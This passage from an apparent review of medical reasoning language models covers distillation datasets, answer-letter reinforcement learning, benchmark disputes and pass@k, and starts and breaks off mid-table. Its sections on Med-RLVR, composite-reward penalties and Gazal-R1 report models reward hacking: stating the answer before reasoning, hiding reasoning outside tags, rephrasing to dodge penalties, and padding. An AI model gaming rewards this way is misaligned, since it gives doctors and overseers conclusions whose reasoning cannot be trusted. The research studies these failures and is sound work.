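| HuatuoGPT-o1, 7B | – | 71.6 | 57.5 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, 8B | – | 74.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, prompted to reason | none | 74.9 | 61.0 |
| m1, 32B | 1,000 | 83.5 | 68.2 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, 70B | – | 86.8 | 70.0 |

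The first thousand traces produced 4.3 of the 6.9 points that the 7B model gained on average, and the other 22,000 or so produced the rest. The choice of traces also seems to matter somewhat. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, their balanced selection of hard questions beat a random thousand by 1.8 points, and *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early (2026)* describes a method that picks better subsets from the same collection.

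The 7B version of m1, trained on the full set of traces, slightly outscored both small HuatuoGPT-o1 models, even though they had gone through reinforcement learning. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning failed to help them, because the m1 models had a stronger teacher, DeepSeek-R1. That teacher had itself learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so the m1 models may have benefited from it indirectly.

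As with Llama 4 Maverick, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's MedQA score varies by tester. Its developers report 72.6%, Huang and colleagues report 74.8%, and *ReasonMed* (Sun, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports 65.4%. This spread of more than nine points is larger than most of the gains in this literature.

### Does longer thinking help?

Huang and colleagues also varied the thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may write before it answers. Accuracy rose with the budget up to about 4,000 tokens, then levelled off or fell. They then tried a technique that had worked in mathematics, replacing the end marker with "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, which forced it to continue. On medical questions this hardly helped, and it sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones.

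One such question, about a girl with Turner's syndrome whose kidneys had fused at their lower ends, was which artery stops fused kidneys from rising to their normal position. The model correctly chose the inferior mesenteric artery, but when the program made it reconsider, it misstated the anatomy and changed its answer. Another question depended on the fact that the anterior ethmoidal artery, which supplies part of the nose, branches from the internal carotid system. The 7B model trained on 1,000 traces lacked this fact and failed, despite writing the longest reasoning of the three m1 models. The other two had the fact and answered quickly.

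Huang and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is the main bottleneck. Rechecking the working can reveal a slip in mathematics, but it can't supply an anatomical fact that the model never learned. Their conclusion seems right for these two cases, though the 4,000-token limit may also have a simpler cause in the length of m1's training traces. Most were around 1,000 tokens long and few exceeded 3,000, whereas those in a comparable mathematics collection mostly ran from 5,000 to 10,000. The m1 models had seen very few examples of useful medical reasoning at greater lengths, and larger models with more medical knowledge might make better use of the extra tokens.

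### Showing the teacher the answer

DeepSeek-R1, the teacher model, failed on more than a third of the questions that Huang and colleagues gave it, so they excluded those questions from the training set. Other groups keep such questions by showing the teacher the correct answer and asking it to write the reasoning.

Wu and colleagues did this for MedReason, but tried to tie the reasoning to established facts. GPT-4o picked out the medical terms in a question and its answer, and a program matched them to entries in PrimeKG, a database of relationships between diseases, symptoms, drugs and genes. The program then found the shortest chains of relationships that linked the question's terms to the answer's. For a patient with difficulty walking, for instance, one chain ran through ataxia (poor coordination) to medulloblastoma, a brain tumour. GPT-4o kept the most relevant chains and wrote an explanation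 based on them.

Wu and colleagues filtered the traces by having a model answer each question using only the trace. They kept the traces that led to the right answer, 32,682 of about 45,000. Filtering raised a student model's average score by 1.1 points, but it mainly tests whether the trace conveys the answer, so a persuasive explanation with a false step can pass.

The same Llama model scored higher on MedQA when fine-tuned on HuatuoGPT-o1's traces (70.2% against 68.4%), but averaged higher over eight tests when fine-tuned on MedReason's (51.2% against 49.9%). Doctors in seven specialties compared pairs of unlabelled explanations, and overall they preferred MedReason's in every specialty. However, they judged accuracy and clarity together, and their preference may partly reflect clarity, because a teacher model given the answer can write a tidy explanation without the false starts of a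 real search.

In *ClinicalGPT-R1*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied HuatuoGPT-o1's search to real patient records. If the search failed three times, they gave the model the diagnosis and had it reason towards it. This keeps difficult patients in the training data, but their traces are explanations written after the fact. Such traces can also mention the supplied answer, so *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) filtered out phrases in which the teacher openly referred to the "ground truth", which a student would never have when seeing a new patient.

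In *Scaling is Not All You Need*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2026) trained the Fleming-R1 series, whose 7B version learned from 103,362 examples before reinforcement learning. For about 20,000 of these, the researchers generated questions from their own medical database, with extra weight on rare diseases and drugs. The teacher, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, was given each question with its correct answer and wrote a concise chain of reasoning connecting the two. On the hardest questions, it revised flawed traces with strategies much like those of HuatuoGPT-o1.

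Fleming-R1 was then trained with GRPO in two stages, first on easy and moderate questions and then on those it kept getting wrong. Both stages rewarded only the right answer and format. The 32B version came close to GPT-4o on MedXpertQA. That is a good result for its size, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's best models score above 70% on that test.

### What a correct final answer leaves unchecked

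| Training data | Did the teacher see the answer? | Main check on the traces | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | No, but the prompt said when its last answer was wrong | GPT-4o compares the final answer with the reference | About 20,000 |
| m1 | No | The final answer must match the key | 23,493 |
| MedReason | Yes | A model must reach the answer from the trace alone | 32,682 |
| ReasonMed | Only when correcting flawed traces | A model checks the answer, the logic and the facts | About 370,000 |

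Filtering traces by their final answer keeps those that reach the correct answer by luck, just as rewarding the final answer reinforces them. The m1 figures allow a rough estimate of their share, since DeepSeek-R1 matched the answer key on 62% of the questions it received. If it had known some answers and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, it would have known about half the answers and guessed correctly on about another eighth of all the questions. About one in five of the traces that passed the filter would then be lucky. The true share may be quite different because DeepSeek-R1 rarely guesses blindly, but a partly informed guess is even more likely to match the key.

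When Sun and colleagues built ReasonMed, they tried to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Three models each wrote three traces for about 195,000 questions, 1.75 million in all. A separate copy of one of these models, Qwen2.5-72B, then judged whether each trace identified the important clinical details, considered all the options and got its medical facts right. About 1.29 million passed. If at least five of the nine traces for a question passed, the researchers kept the best two. If two to four passed, GPT-4o-mini improved the best two using the verifier's list of errors. For harder questions, OpenAI's o1 wrote the reasoning.

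Judging facts is much harder than comparing an answer with a key, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their checks rely entirely on language models that may share systematic errors. Their experiments also raise doubts about how much the full traces contribute. On MedQA, a 7B model trained only on short summaries of the reasoning scored 67.5%, and one trained on the full traces scored 66.3%, a difference within the margin of error. The full traces did help on MedMCQA, where the model trained on them scored almost four points higher.

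Fine-tuning on mostly accurate reasoning traces can still lead a student model to write inaccurate ones. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on MedQA reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.2, then used another model, Kimi-K2.6, to judge each step of the traces separately. The student's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3%, or from 74.7% to 84.4% with a majority vote over 64 responses. But the share of its reasoning steps with a factual error also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% in the teacher's traces.

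An answer filter would not have removed the problem. Jiang and colleagues found that the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5% even on the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training. They also found that most of the improvement in voting came from questions where the right option had previously been the student's second choice. A modest shift in its preferences was enough to correct those answers, but the student had learned to write like an expert without all the knowledge needed to get the many medical claims in its traces right.

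The exact error rates depend on the judge, and two smaller judge models agreed with each other only moderately about which steps were wrong. But the error rate rose after training under every combination of judge and prompt, by 7.7 to 19.8 points. A clinical expert's blinded review of 150 steps also found an increase, from 27.4% of steps before training to 40.7% after.

The effect was smaller in 14B and 32B students, and it reversed in Mistral-7B, a much weaker model whose answers and reasoning both improved. Distillation seems most likely to damage reasoning when the student can imitate the teacher's style but doesn't know enough to get the facts right. Its errors can then spread, because developers reuse students as teachers. For example, HuatuoGPT-o1-70B was one of the three models used to generate ReasonMed's traces.

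## Reinforcement learning from the answer letter alone

In February 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained a small model, Med-RLVR, without any distilled traces. They gave it exam questions and rewarded it for choosing the right letter. In May, AlphaMed used larger models and an even simpler reward. Both models improved on exams they hadn't trained on, but Med-RLVR also learned to get the reward with very little reasoning.

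### Med-RLVR

Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B, a base model not trained to follow instructions, and trained it with PPO for ten passes through MedQA's 10,178 training questions. They prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward was 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a response in the wrong format.

The Med-RLVR paper compared its model with the same base model fine-tuned on the same questions and answers, also for ten passes. It tried three learning rates for the fine-tuning to make this a strong baseline. The two models did about equally well on the MedQA test, but the Med-RLVR model scored about 8 points higher on the 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a gap that would rarely arise by chance with so many questions.

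Zhang and colleagues think the fine-tuned model learned shortcuts that worked only on MedQA, while Med-RLVR learned to reason. That may be right, but the two models differed in more than the training method. The fine-tuned model learned from bare answer letters and answered without reasoning, whereas Med-RLVR wrote a trace first. The 8-point gap could come from reinforcement learning or simply from writing something before answering. A third model, fine-tuned on worked traces for the same questions, would have helped separate the two explanations. The HuatuoGPT-o1 experiments suggest that this distinction matters, because fine-tuning on bare exam answers barely helped that model, while fine-tuning on even short written responses helped a good deal.

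### Six stages of training

Zhang and colleagues also followed how the model's responses changed during training, and they distinguish six stages.

| Stage | What the model wrote | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Format failure | A brief answer without the tags | Recommends supportive therapy for a young man in the emergency department, in plain text |
| 2. Verbose formatter | Long reasoning inside the tags | Takes the possible causes of a man's kidney trouble one by one and chooses cholesterol embolisation |
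| 3. Concise structurer | Shorter reasoning inside the tags | Chooses clopidogrel for a man with chest pain after a sentence on each of the other drugs |
| 4. Direct answer hacker | The answer at the start of a very short trace | Names ketotifen eye drops as the best treatment for itchy, watery eyes |
| 5. Step-by-step exploit | Long reasoning before the opening tag | Discusses a woman's abdominal pain at length, then puts only "Obstruction of the cystic duct" between the thinking tags |
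| 6. Reintegrated reasoning | Brief reasoning inside the tags again, with some exploits remaining | Chooses clopidogrel for the man with chest pain in two sentences |

Naming the answer first and reasoning outside the tags are both forms of reward hacking, or raising the reward in a way that doesn't serve its purpose. Naming the answer first seems more serious, because a trace that opens with "The correct answer is C" and then defends C gives a doctor little basis for judging whether C is a good idea. Zhang and colleagues hadn't seen this behaviour in mathematics or programming, and they suspect that the short list of options causes it.

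Reasoning outside the tags is a milder problem, since the model still worked through the woman's case before answering. But a hospital system that displayed only the text between the thinking tags would show doctors a conclusion with no reasons.

Zhang and colleagues tried penalising early answers, but the model still produced them in different wording. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B. They also tried subtracting reward for wrong letters, which slightly lowered accuracy and made early answers more common. They suggest that a larger or already fine-tuned base model might behave better, but they left that for later work.

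The remaining reasoning was weak. The man with chest pain is 65 and has asthma. In the third stage, the trace recommends beta-blockers for him and then rejects propranolol, which is a beta-blocker, as "not the best choice for this patient". It rejects the other three drugs with the same phrase. The obvious reason to reject propranolol is that it can trigger an asthma attack, but the trace doesn't mention asthma. By the sixth stage, the trace no longer mentions the rejected drugs and gives the man's normal heart function as a reason for choosing an antiplatelet drug, which makes no medical sense. Both versions lead to clopidogrel, so they received the same reward.

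Med-RLVR also never checked its own work, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero had in mathematics. Researchers had hoped to see the same "aha moment" in medicine. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Medical-R1*, didn't see it either when they trained Gemma 3 12B, a model four times as large, on 500 MedQA questions. They had seen it in an earlier experiment that included harder questions from MedXpertQA, but they stopped using those because MedXpertQA is a test set. Harder questions may therefore encourage self-checking more than a larger model does, although one informal experiment is weak evidence.

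### AlphaMed

Liu and colleagues trained AlphaMed with a reward of 1 or 0. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 that Meta had trained to follow instructions, so the models could already write out reasoning on request. Each update used 64 questions with eight responses per question, and each run lasted 300 updates.

Liu and colleagues had the 8B model answer every training question five times and sorted the questions into six levels by how often it got them right, from always to never. They drew 200 questions per level from each of MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, and trained a separate 8B model on each set of 1,200. The largest gains were 15.5 points on MedQA and 8.8 on MedXpertQA. All three models performed about as well as HuatuoGPT-o1-8B or better, without training on any of GPT-4o's traces.

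Even a set of 1,200 questions can provide a lot of training. Over 300 updates, the model goes through the set sixteen times, and the verifier scores about 128 of its attempts at each question.

The source of the questions made a clear difference. On the six tests that Liu and colleagues used, the untrained model averages 50.8% and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B averages 58.0%.

| Source of the training questions | Average after training on 1,200 | Average after training on 2,400 |
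|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59.0 | 59.9 |
| MedMCQA | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| PubMedQA | 55.7 | 55.6 |

Combining the MedQA and MedMCQA sets helped further, but adding PubMedQA lowered the average. On PubMedQA, the training reward started high, rose quickly and levelled off after about 20 updates, roughly one pass through the questions. The share of questions with both right and wrong responses, the only ones that give GRPO a training signal, also fell quickly.

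MedQA's questions are by far the longest of the three, and Liu and colleagues propose length as a rough guide to how much a model can learn from a question. Three datasets are too few to test that idea, especially since they also differ in who wrote the questions and how reliable the answers are.

The effect of difficulty varied by benchmark. When Liu and colleagues added difficulty levels to the training set one at a time, starting with the easiest, MedXpertQA scores rose steadily. Scores on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA peaked at moderate difficulty and fell once the training set included the two hardest levels. Because each step also added more questions, they then compared separate easy, medium and hard sets. The hard set again gave the best result on MedXpertQA, but the easy and medium sets did better on the other benchmarks.

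A model trained only on the easiest level, questions that Llama had already answered correctly five times out of five, still beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B on MedXpertQA. Of the results for the different levels, this one is the hardest to explain as a gain in medical knowledge. Liu and colleagues argue that if a model can score well without seeing a difficult question in training, a high score on these tests may not reflect genuine reasoning.

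The training set for the final models combined all of MedQA's training questions with about 9,000 from MedMCQA, spread over the six levels, for a total of 19,178.

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MMLU-Pro, medical | GPQA, medical | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.7 | 56.2 | 75.2 | 58.7 | 42.7 | 13.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, 8B | 72.6 | 60.4 | 79.2 | 63.7 | 55.4 | 16.8 |
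| AlphaMed, 8B | 76.2 | 64.5 | 80.4 | 66.7 | 58.4 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.4 | 72.5 | 78.5 | 74.5 | 55.7 | 21.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, 70B | 83.3 | 73.6 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 66.7 | 26.4 |
| AlphaMed, 70B | 87.5 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 79.6 | 77.5 | 32.6 |

The 8B model trained on 1,200 MedQA questions achieved about three-quarters of the final model's average gain. The 70B model beat three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3) on MMLU-Pro and MedXpertQA.

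AlphaMed's lead over HuatuoGPT-o1 depends partly on who ran the tests. The m1 researchers measured the 70B version of HuatuoGPT-o1 at 86.8% on MedQA, which would leave AlphaMed less than a point ahead. The six-point lead on MedXpertQA is better evidence because neither model trained on that exam's questions.

AlphaMed's traces are longer and more orderly than Med-RLVR's, with numbered steps and a comment on each option. Liu and colleagues present three of them as examples of interpretable clinical reasoning. In one, the model has to predict what an X-ray will show in a three-year-old boy with a barking cough and noisy breathing. It diagnoses croup and correctly chooses the "steeple sign", a tapering of the airway below the voice box, which would have earned the full reward. But it places this sign on a side view of the neck, while doctors look for it on a front view. It also links one of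 the wrong options, the "thumbprint sign", to a narrowed windpipe. That is actually a sign of epiglottitis, a dangerous swelling that a doctor would want to rule out in a child like this.

### Training on ten questions

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) cut the number of training questions much further in *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection*, training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on ten MedQA questions. To choose the questions, they had the untrained model answer every question once and measured how far its internal state moved between the start and end of the trace. They picked questions with large movements that also differed from one another.

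| Training questions | MedQA | MedXpertQA, reasoning | MedXpertQA, understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Ten at random | 45.3 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| Ten selected | 50.4 | 9.6 | 12.2 |
| All 10,200 | 52.2 | 10.3 | 12.4 |

Training on ten well-chosen questions produced about nine-tenths of the MedQA gain from the full set, and ten random ones produced nearly two-thirds. Ten questions can't cover much medicine, so the model must have learned something that applied to almost every question.

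MedXpertQA has ten options per question, so blind guessing would score about 10%. The untrained model scored far below that, probably because many of its responses contained no usable answer. Wu, Cai and colleagues capped responses at 3,072 tokens, and the model may often have reached the limit before it finished. Even after training on all 10,200 questions, it did little better than chance, so much of its improvement on this exam could have come from learning to finish and state an answer. The same explanation can't account for AlphaMed's 32.6%, which is well above chance.

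Small training sets don't always help. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment with 500 questions, scores on four broad tests rose or fell by no more than 1.3 points. They updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and they sampled only three responses per question. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, three responses will all be right or all be wrong about 52% of the time, and the model would then learn nothing from that question on that pass. With eight responses, this would happen about 17% of the time.

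### Penalising the exploits

Zhang and colleagues had described reward hacking in medical training without finding a cure. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried to penalise both exploits with fixed rules. Their reward is

$$R = R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

The first term is the usual reward for a correct letter in the correct format. The second penalizes traces that resemble any of a list of giveaway phrases, such as "the correct answer is". A small language model converts the trace and the phrases into vectors that represent their meaning, and if the trace is similar enough to any phrase, the similarity score becomes the penalty. The third term is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the opening tag.

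This formula can still reward a giveaway. Suppose a trace has a similarity of 0.8 to one of the phrases and ends on the right letter. If the letter still earns its full point, the penalty of 0.4 leaves a reward of 0.6, while a trace with no giveaway that ends on the wrong letter gets 0.

Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 MedQA questions and tested them on 200 questions from each of two exams. The comparison models were trained with ordinary RLVR, without the penalties.

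| Model and reward | MedQA accuracy | MedQA hacking rate | MMLU-Pro health accuracy | MMLU-Pro health hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary reward | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, with penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary reward | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |

The penalties clearly changed Qwen's behaviour on both exams. Llama's improvement on MedQA is small enough to be due to chance, and on MMLU-Pro its hacking rate rose while its accuracy fell. Llama had hacked least on MedQA before any of this training, at 3%.

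The hacking rate is also measured with the same two rules that set the penalties. If the model learns to phrase a giveaway in a way the rules miss, both the penalty and the measured rate fall. Zhang and colleagues' model had escaped their penalty in this way. The rules did catch the milder exploit of writing too much text before the opening tag. In one breakdown of results without the penalties, 13% of responses did this, while at most 1% triggered the giveaway rule. The penalties reduced the 13% to 2%, so they mainly taught the model to put its reasoning in the right place.

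Independent evaluations left the effect of the penalties unclear. Tarek and Beheshti had GPT-4o and a medical model, MedGemma, score 50 responses for reasoning quality and reward hacking, and the two models' scores were almost uncorrelated with each other on both measures. Fifteen people preferred the penalised Llama's responses to the original model's, but the original had received none of the training, so their preference could reflect the fine-tuning as easily as the penalties.

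Another approach is to require a minimum amount of reasoning. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) describes a model that judges whether statements about clinical guidelines are true. The model receives a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and it writes at least 50 words of reasoning. This rules out bare verdicts, but a model can write 50 words defending a verdict it has already chosen.

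Rewarding length can also create new exploits. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model for the health technology company TachyHealth. They first penalised overlong responses. The average response shrank from 1,428 tokens to 245 before recovering to 465, and some of the short ones were badly written and seemed to contain made-up facts. They then switched to a reward that favoured short responses when the answer was right and long ones when it was wrong, hoping the model would reason more about questions it was failing. The model began padding its responses with repeated phrases, so they added a penalty for repeated three-word sequences.

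Even with all these terms in place, at around update 526 the model began to put nearly every word in bold, add meaningless filler and contradict itself. It recovered as training continued. Adly and colleagues also saw correct letters after illogical or factually wrong reasoning, which rules about length and repetition can't detect.

### Letter rewards after fine-tuning

Liu, Shu and colleagues, by contrast, based the reward for the Fleming-R1 models only on the answer and the format. They deliberately left out length and all other criteria to give the model fewer things to exploit.

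Fine-tuning their 7B model on the teacher's traces raised its MedQA score from 59.9% to 67.2%, and the two stages of reinforcement learning with this reward then raised it to 75.1%. On MedXpertQA, the scores were 12.0%, 16.1% and 19.1%. Most of the MedQA gain from reinforcement learning came in the second stage, which used harder questions. However, Liu, Shu and colleagues didn't report a version that received the same amount of extra training through fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from the additional training itself.

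Liu, Shu and colleagues also used another language model to judge how often a correct answer came with a serious flaw in the reasoning. On MedQA, this happened in 6.9% of correct answers from Fleming-R1's 7B model and 9.2% of those from HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. On MedXpertQA, the figures were 8.4% and 19.8%. This is encouraging for such a simple reward, but the two models had different teachers and training questions, so the comparison can't show whether reinforcement learning improved Fleming-R1's reasoning. The researchers also regard the judge's figures as only a rough guide.

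In September 2026, Zhu, Liu and colleagues reported a similar comparison in *InfiMed2* for a newer model that reads medical images as well as text. They trained the 4B version on 21,529 questions, of which 2,000 were text-only licensing questions. Nine-tenths of the reward depended on the answer and one-tenth on the format. They prioritized questions that the model had answered correctly three to five times out of eight, the range in which GRPO's updates are largest. The model scored higher on all five tests than it had after fine-tuning alone, rising from 42.7% to 46.3% on the image part of MedXpertQA.

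| Model | Starting point for reinforcement learning | Average before | Average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMed, 8B | General instruction-following model | 50.8 | 61.4 | 10.6 |
| AlphaMed, 70B | General instruction-following model | 63.5 | 72.2 | 8.7 |
| Fleming-R1, 7B | Fine-tuned on medical traces | 58.5 | 63.4 | 4.9 |
| Fleming-R1, 32B | General reasoning model | 72.9 | 75.4 | 2.5 |
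| InfiMed2, 4B | Fine-tuned on medical answers and explanations | 64.8 | 66.7 | 1.9 |
| Gazal-R1, 32B | Fine-tuned on medical traces | 79.0 | 80.0 | 1.0 |

The averages cover different tests, and models with high scores have less room to improve, so the gains are only loosely comparable. Still, the letter reward added most to the two models that hadn't already been trained in long-form or medical reasoning. The others gained between 1 and 5 points. Gazal-R1's MedQA score rose by only 0.2 points, which is two or three questions, and its MedMCQA score fell by 0.4. Fine-tuning on traces and rewarding the letter seem to teach partly the same thing, so whichever comes second adds less.

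In Zhu and colleagues' tests, model size made more difference than reinforcement learning. Their 27B model averaged 73.7% after fine-tuning alone, seven percentage points above the 4B model with reinforcement learning.

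## Whether training adds knowledge, adds reasoning or brings out what was there

A higher exam score after training can come from new medical facts, from better reasoning with facts the model already had, or from more reliably giving correct answers that it used to give only some of the time. The last possibility would explain how rewarding the correct multiple-choice letter can raise scores so quickly, but that kind of improvement would be little help with a patient whose disease the model has no information about.

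Knowledge and reasoning are hard to separate. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines knowledge retrieval as recalling information with little or no change, and reasoning as deriving information through steps such as inference, calculation or comparison. It places tasks on a continuum because most need both. For example, to choose nitrofurantoin for the pregnant woman, a model has to recall which drugs are safe in pregnancy and apply that to her case.

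### Sorting the questions

*Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 12,609 questions from eleven medical test sets by whether they mainly need recall or reasoning. The researchers trained a small language model on the MedXpertQA questions, which experts had already labelled this way, and applied it to the other sets. The model agreed with the experts' labels on 81 of 100 held-out questions, and a medical expert labelling the same questions agreed on 79. A classifier that used only question length reached 72%, so the split between recall and reasoning partly reflects how long the questions are.

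Only 32.8% of the questions mainly needed reasoning. The share was 65.4% in MedQA, 8.5% in MedMCQA and 4.2% in PubMedQA, so a higher average across these three could come largely from better recall.

Every model that Thapa and colleagues tested scored lower on reasoning questions than on recall questions. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B got 56.9% on recall and 44.8% on reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 got 75.3% and 64.3%. The researchers conclude that progress on these benchmarks comes mostly from better factual recall. But MedXpertQA, one of the hardest sets, makes up 40% of the reasoning questions and only 9% of the recall questions. Without it, DeepSeek-R1 scores 79.1% on recall and 83.6% on reasoning. On MedXpertQA alone, it scores 37.5% and 35.9%. DeepSeek-R1's gap therefore comes mostly from MedXpertQA's larger share of the reasoning questions, and it doesn't show that the model reasons worse than it recalls.

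The training experiments in the same study are more informative. Thapa and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on m1's traces, then trained it further on 7,627 hard questions of one type or the other.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 48.4 | 36.0 |
| Prompted to reason step by step | 56.9 | 40.7 |
| Fine-tuned on m1's traces | 60.5 | 47.1 |
| Also fine-tuned on hard reasoning questions | 60.5 | 49.1 |
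| Instead trained with GRPO on hard reasoning questions | 63.6 | 49.0 |
| Instead trained with GRPO on hard recall questions | 62.7 | 48.7 |

GRPO on reasoning questions improved recall more than it improved reasoning, and GRPO on recall questions had almost the same effect. The differences between the two runs are small enough to be due to chance. This suggests a general improvement in how the model answers exam questions, because the choice of questions should have mattered more if reinforcement learning mainly taught the skill they demand. The only medical information in the reward is the correct letter for each question, so much of the gain in recall probably came from facts that the model already had but didn't always use.

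Prompting the untrained model to reason step by step also raised its overall score from 44.4% to 51.6%, about as much as fine-tuning it on traces from HuatuoGPT-o1 (51.9%) or MedReason (50.4%). Showing the untrained model two similar MedReason examples with each test question, without changing any parameters, gave 52.8%. Only fine-tuning on m1's traces did clearly better, at 56.1%. Training on the m1 questions with answers but no traces reached only 47.8%, so the higher score here came from the traces themselves.

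Ordinary accuracy can also fail to show an improvement in reasoning. Thapa and colleagues started each response with a wrong answer and an expression of doubt, then let the model continue. The accuracy of a Llama model fine-tuned on HuatuoGPT-o1's traces fell from 51.9% to 32.6%. The released HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which had also gone through reinforcement learning, fell only from 52.9% to 45.2%. Reinforcement learning seems to have made that model better at abandoning a wrong answer, but GRPO brought no such gain to the model trained on m1's traces, which lost about 11 points both before and after it. Starting a quarter of the fine-tuning examples with a wrong guess cut the loss to under 3 points.

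### Grading the steps

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) examined the traces instead of the questions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HuatuoGPT-o1's data and had GPT-4o divide its traces into steps. Their Knowledge Index is the share of steps whose medical claims agree with textbook passages, again according to GPT-4o. Their second measure, information gain, tracks how much each step helps a separate, untrained model predict the right answer. For a trace of *t* steps it is

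$$\Delta I = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\mathrm{PPL}_{i-1} - \mathrm{PPL}_i\right)$$

where PPLᵢ is the perplexity of the right answer after step *i*, a measure of how unexpected that answer is.

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised average accuracy on five medical tests from 52.8% to 60.0%. The Knowledge Index rose only from 63.4 to 64.2, and information gain barely changed, from 2.347 to 2.348. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning improves medical reasoning by pruning false or irrelevant knowledge. Their averages give little support for this in the fine-tuned model, because accuracy rose seven points with almost no change in either measure. The measures may be too crude, however. For example, a false statement that happens to point to the right answer increases information gain.

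The pruning explanation is more plausible for the base model. Its Knowledge Index rose by at least ten points when the researchers applied reinforcement learning to it directly. The model had no example traces to copy facts from, so training probably led it to make fewer false claims and to rely more on true ones already encoded in it.

Skill in mathematical reasoning didn't make up for missing medical knowledge. After the same medical fine-tuning, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 38.1% and the ordinary Qwen model averaged 52.8%. However, DeepSeek built the distilled model from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, so it may have had less medical knowledge from the start.

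### Could the base model already do it?

RLVR may do no more than make a model's good responses more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled responses is right. If each response is right with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With *k* = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. With a large *k*, it shows whether the model can reach the answer at all.

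Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average pass@1 rises from 0.10 to 0.45, but its average pass@32 falls from 0.97 to 0.50. The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but the base model is likely to solve more of the problems when given 32 attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that RLVR helps a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but doesn't give it new ones. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, stayed ahead of its base model at every number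 of attempts, which suggests that distillation can add reasoning that RLVR can't.

A base model might score higher in this comparison through lucky answers, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning traces for the hardest problems that each model solved. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 problems and the RLVR model for 23 of 25, so luck doesn't explain the result on that set.

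Wen and colleagues think pass@k gives too much credit to correct answers reached by bad reasoning, so they counted a response as a success only if its answer was correct and a judge model approved its reasoning. On this stricter measure, a 32-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with RLVR beat its base model at every *k* they tested, up to 1,024. The result depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, though they checked some of its verdicts by hand.

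Another reply is that making existing skills more reliable can amount to a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution is roughly the product of the chances of completing each step. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it solves the problem 0.6% of the time. If training raises the rate per step to 90%, it solves the problem 35% of the time. Before training, the model almost never solves the problem, even though it can already do every step. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned to combine skills from pre-training, but describes it as unclear whether they can learn entirely new ones.

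Recent work suggests that training brings gains and losses together. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some mathematics problems a base model couldn't solve in 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more problems became unsolvable. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base models at large *k*, but two with 7 billion didn't. The losses came from the 2–3% of solvable problems on which the trained model kept repeating the same wrong answer. If this happened in medicine, asking the model again would be a poor safeguard, because it would repeat its wrong answer and seem confident.

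### Why exam questions spoil the measure

Pass@k works badly on multiple-choice questions because a model that guesses will soon hit the right letter.

| Chance of at least one right answer | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
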